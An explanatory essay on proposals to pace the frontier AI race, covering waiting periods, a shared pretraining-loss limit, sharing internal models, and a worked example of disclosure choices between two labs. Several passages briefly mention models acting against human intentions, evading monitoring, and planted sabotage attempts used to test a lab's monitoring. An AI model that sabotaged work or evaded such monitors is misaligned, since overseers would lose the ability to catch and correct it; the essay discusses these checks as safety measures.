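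Critics disagree about whether the plan asks too little or too much. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, found a 14-day wait extremely inadequate. Lifland supports the waiting period but thinks reducing risk to a very low level would require many years of slowdown, and therefore an international agreement, because America's lead over China is much shorter than that. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent argued in September that the United States can't pause because "the Chinese won't pause." Amodei also opposes a pause and wants tighter export controls to protect the American lead while labs slow down.

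The plan could also protect incumbents. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, described Amodei as asking the government to impose Anthropic's own proposals on every frontier company, and reported that the idea was poorly received elsewhere. The rules would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, which would exempt most start-ups but not a challenger close to catching up. If compliance cost $50 million a year, it would take 10 percent of revenue at a company earning $500 million, but only 0.25 percent at one earning $20 billion.

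Amodei's plan would at least not shield large labs from other rules. It would let states pass stronger laws in most areas, and companies that obeyed the federal law could still be liable for harm they caused, according to passages quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*.

### A shared limit on capability

A waiting period sets a minimum time between steps. OpenAI's Pachocki has suggested limiting the size of the steps instead. Labs would agree on a numerical limit on capability, which most promises to slow down lack. None would exceed it until they could understand and monitor AI well enough, for example by developing a better way to check a model's reasoning.

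The number would come mainly from pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the next token (a piece of text) before later training teaches it to solve problems and follow instructions. If a model gives the correct token a probability p, its loss on that token is −log p, so a lower average loss is better. With natural logarithms, an average of 0.69 means a typical probability of about 50 percent. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes Pachocki as expecting new transformative abilities to appear at a loss of around 0.68 to 0.7.

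OpenAI published its loss figures first. According to *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Pachocki acknowledged that this would give competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand" but thought shared safety measures were more urgent. A few weeks later, on 4 December, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan, published Anthropic's figures too, which he described as "responding in kind" in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026).

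That exchange is a small example of one lab's openness encouraging another's. In Kocourek's model, by contrast, a firm never reveals a breakthrough after its rival has revealed one. The example may not extend to the labs' most closely guarded secrets, because loss curves are less sensitive than news of a breakthrough and both labs wanted to look cooperative. OpenAI's figures could also provoke competitors. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) saw a remarkable acceleration in those figures over the past year or so.

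Kaplan's main objection is that loss does not measure anything a model learns after pretraining. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives the figures behind this objection, which are four OpenAI models' ratings on Anthropic's internal capability score.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Almost the same as o1 | 127 |
| o1 | Almost the same as GPT-4o | 142.5 |
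| GPT-4.5 | Lower than o3 | 137 |
| o3 | Higher than GPT-4.5 | 149 |

A limit based on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, although o3 was more capable. It would also encourage labs to rely more on reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful behaviour. Kaplan thinks this kind of training is more likely to produce models that act against human intentions. Anthropic has evidence that flawed reinforcement-learning exercises contributed to some recent incidents.

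Labs could also cheat by changing their training in ways that worsen a model's loss without making it weaker. Larsen and colleagues give the example of an extremely capable model that would predict ordinary text badly because it never uses the letter Z.

Honest labs would still have trouble comparing their numbers, because they divide text into tokens differently. Suppose Lab A uses 1.3 tokens per word and has a loss of 0.70 per token, while Lab B uses 1.6 tokens per word and has a loss of 0.60. B looks better per token, but its loss per word is 0.96 and A's is 0.91, so A predicts the text better. Davidmanheim points out that, because of this difference, a naive comparison would make Anthropic's models look closer to the limit than OpenAI's. Measuring every model's loss per word on the same text would remove most of the problem.

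Kaplan would add three measures: a model's overall capability once training is complete, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. These would make the commitment harder to game but more complicated. Lifland prefers to cap the computing power that labs use for AI research, because deciding whether a model is safe enough to proceed involves contested judgements. Inspectors can also count chips more easily than they can measure a model's ability to hide something.

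Any fixed limit holds back the leader first. Other labs can catch up while the leader waits, which may make them more willing to accept the limit. But several labs could then reach the limit together and race ahead as soon as it rises. Each lab could adopt the limit separately, as Kaplan describes, which would carry less competition-law risk than a joint agreement.

### Sharing models and research

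A more radical proposal, called internal model transparency, would make a lead less useful by sharing it. A lab that started using a new model in its own research would have to give researchers at other labs access to it.

Labs value access to each other's models. In August 2025, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to its Claude models, partly because OpenAI's staff were using Anthropic's programming tool.

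Sharing could slow a race. Suppose Lab A can spend $2 billion on a model that would speed up AI research by half. If only A can use the model, the resulting lead is worth $3 billion, so A builds it. If every lab gets the model on the same day, A gains no lead and has a reason to let another lab pay for it. When enough labs think this way, fewer try to automate research.

A could also sell the model. A system that speeds up AI research is probably good at programming in general, and customers might pay $2.5 billion for it, in which case A would build it even if rivals could use it too. Customers already spend a lot on AI programming tools, so this is a serious weakness in the proposal.

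Sharing could also help trailing labs catch up. A lab that was about to give up might keep competing once it could use the leader's best research tool. Total progress would then speed up, at least for a while, and more labs would have to cooperate on any later slowdown. But no single company could easily get far ahead, and safety researchers elsewhere could find faults that the model's developer had missed.

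Checking compliance looks fairly easy compared with inspecting a whole lab, because an evaluator could give the same tasks to the internal and shared versions and compare the results. The rule would need to prevent a lab from charging its rivals excessive prices or serving them too slowly to be useful. Sharing a dangerous model would give more people access to it, so the shared version would need strong security.

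*AI 2040*, a plan from the AI Futures Project, goes much further and would have labs immediately publish every improvement in how they build AI. As in Gan's extreme case, no lab could then gain from a secret discovery, and researchers everywhere could work on making the same methods safe. The plan combines this with an international agreement to control data centres and training.

The agreement is essential because, without limits on training, every published discovery would help every developer go faster. Openness on this scale would also be very hard to verify. Inspectors would have to look for ideas that thousands of researchers had decided not to mention, whereas internal model transparency concerns a few finished models. Publication also can't be undone, so if the agreement collapsed after five years, a developer that resumed racing would keep everything it had learned from the others.

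### One model, three disclosures

Suppose Labs A and B are competing for a $100 million contract that will go to whichever releases a suitable model first. B plans to release on 1 July after eight weeks of safety tests. It could release on 1 June by halving the tests, but expects this to cost $30 million in repairs, refunds and lost trust.

Hurrying wins B the contract only if A releases in June, because B loses to an earlier release and beats a later one whether or not it hurries. B should therefore hurry if it thinks A is more than 30 percent likely to release in June. The probabilities below are invented to show how A's choice of disclosure could matter.

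| What B learns about A's model | A releases before June | A releases in June | A releases later | B's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing new | 20% | 25% | 55% | Keeps its schedule |
| Public date of 15 June | 5% | 65% | 30% | Hurries |
| Confidential notice that stays secret | 20% | 25% | 55% | Keeps its schedule |
| Confidential notice that leaks as a rumour | 35% | 35% | 30% | Hurries |
| Verified condition without a date | 5% | 20% | 75% | Keeps its schedule |

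The public date makes B cut its tests. It also lowers A's chance of being first from 45 percent to 5, which hurts A unless the date persuades the customer to wait. The date would also make it harder for A to delay if its tests revealed a serious fault in May.

A confidential notice to a regulator avoids both problems as long as nobody leaks it, and the regulator can examine the model early. giga.law's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House* reports that Google, Microsoft and SpaceXAI have agreed to share early versions of their models with the US Commerce Department before release. If A and B both send notices, the regulator can also see whether they are shortening their tests in response to each other.

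But B gains no reassurance from a notice it never sees, and a leaked notice could be worse than none. The benefit depends on secrecy, as with Ding's confidential warnings, and secrecy also makes it harder for the public to judge the regulator. ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) urged President Trump to publish the government's framework for reviewing frontier models. The government could publish the rules and still keep release dates confidential.

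For the verified condition, suppose A gives no release date but promises not to release its model until METR confirms that A's monitoring catches at least 95 of 100 sabotage attempts that METR has planted. B now knows that A can't rush out an untested model and thinks A will probably need until July or later to pass, so B keeps its eight weeks of tests.

This calms B partly because B expects A to be late. If B learned that A was likely to pass in June, the chance of a June release could rise above 30 percent and B would hurry, as it does with the public date. The condition also lowers A's chance of being first from 45 percent to 25 percent. A lab that cares mainly about the contract would not volunteer for this condition, which is why offers of restraint, like Anthropic's in June, usually depend on what others do.

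If B has to meet the same condition, and METR needs eight weeks to test each model, B can no longer gain a month by cutting its tests. B might still try to finish training sooner, perhaps by moving computing power away from safety research, so METR would also have to check how the labs use their chips.

A could also give the regulator its planned date and publish only the condition. B would then know what could stop A's release but would not have a date to beat.
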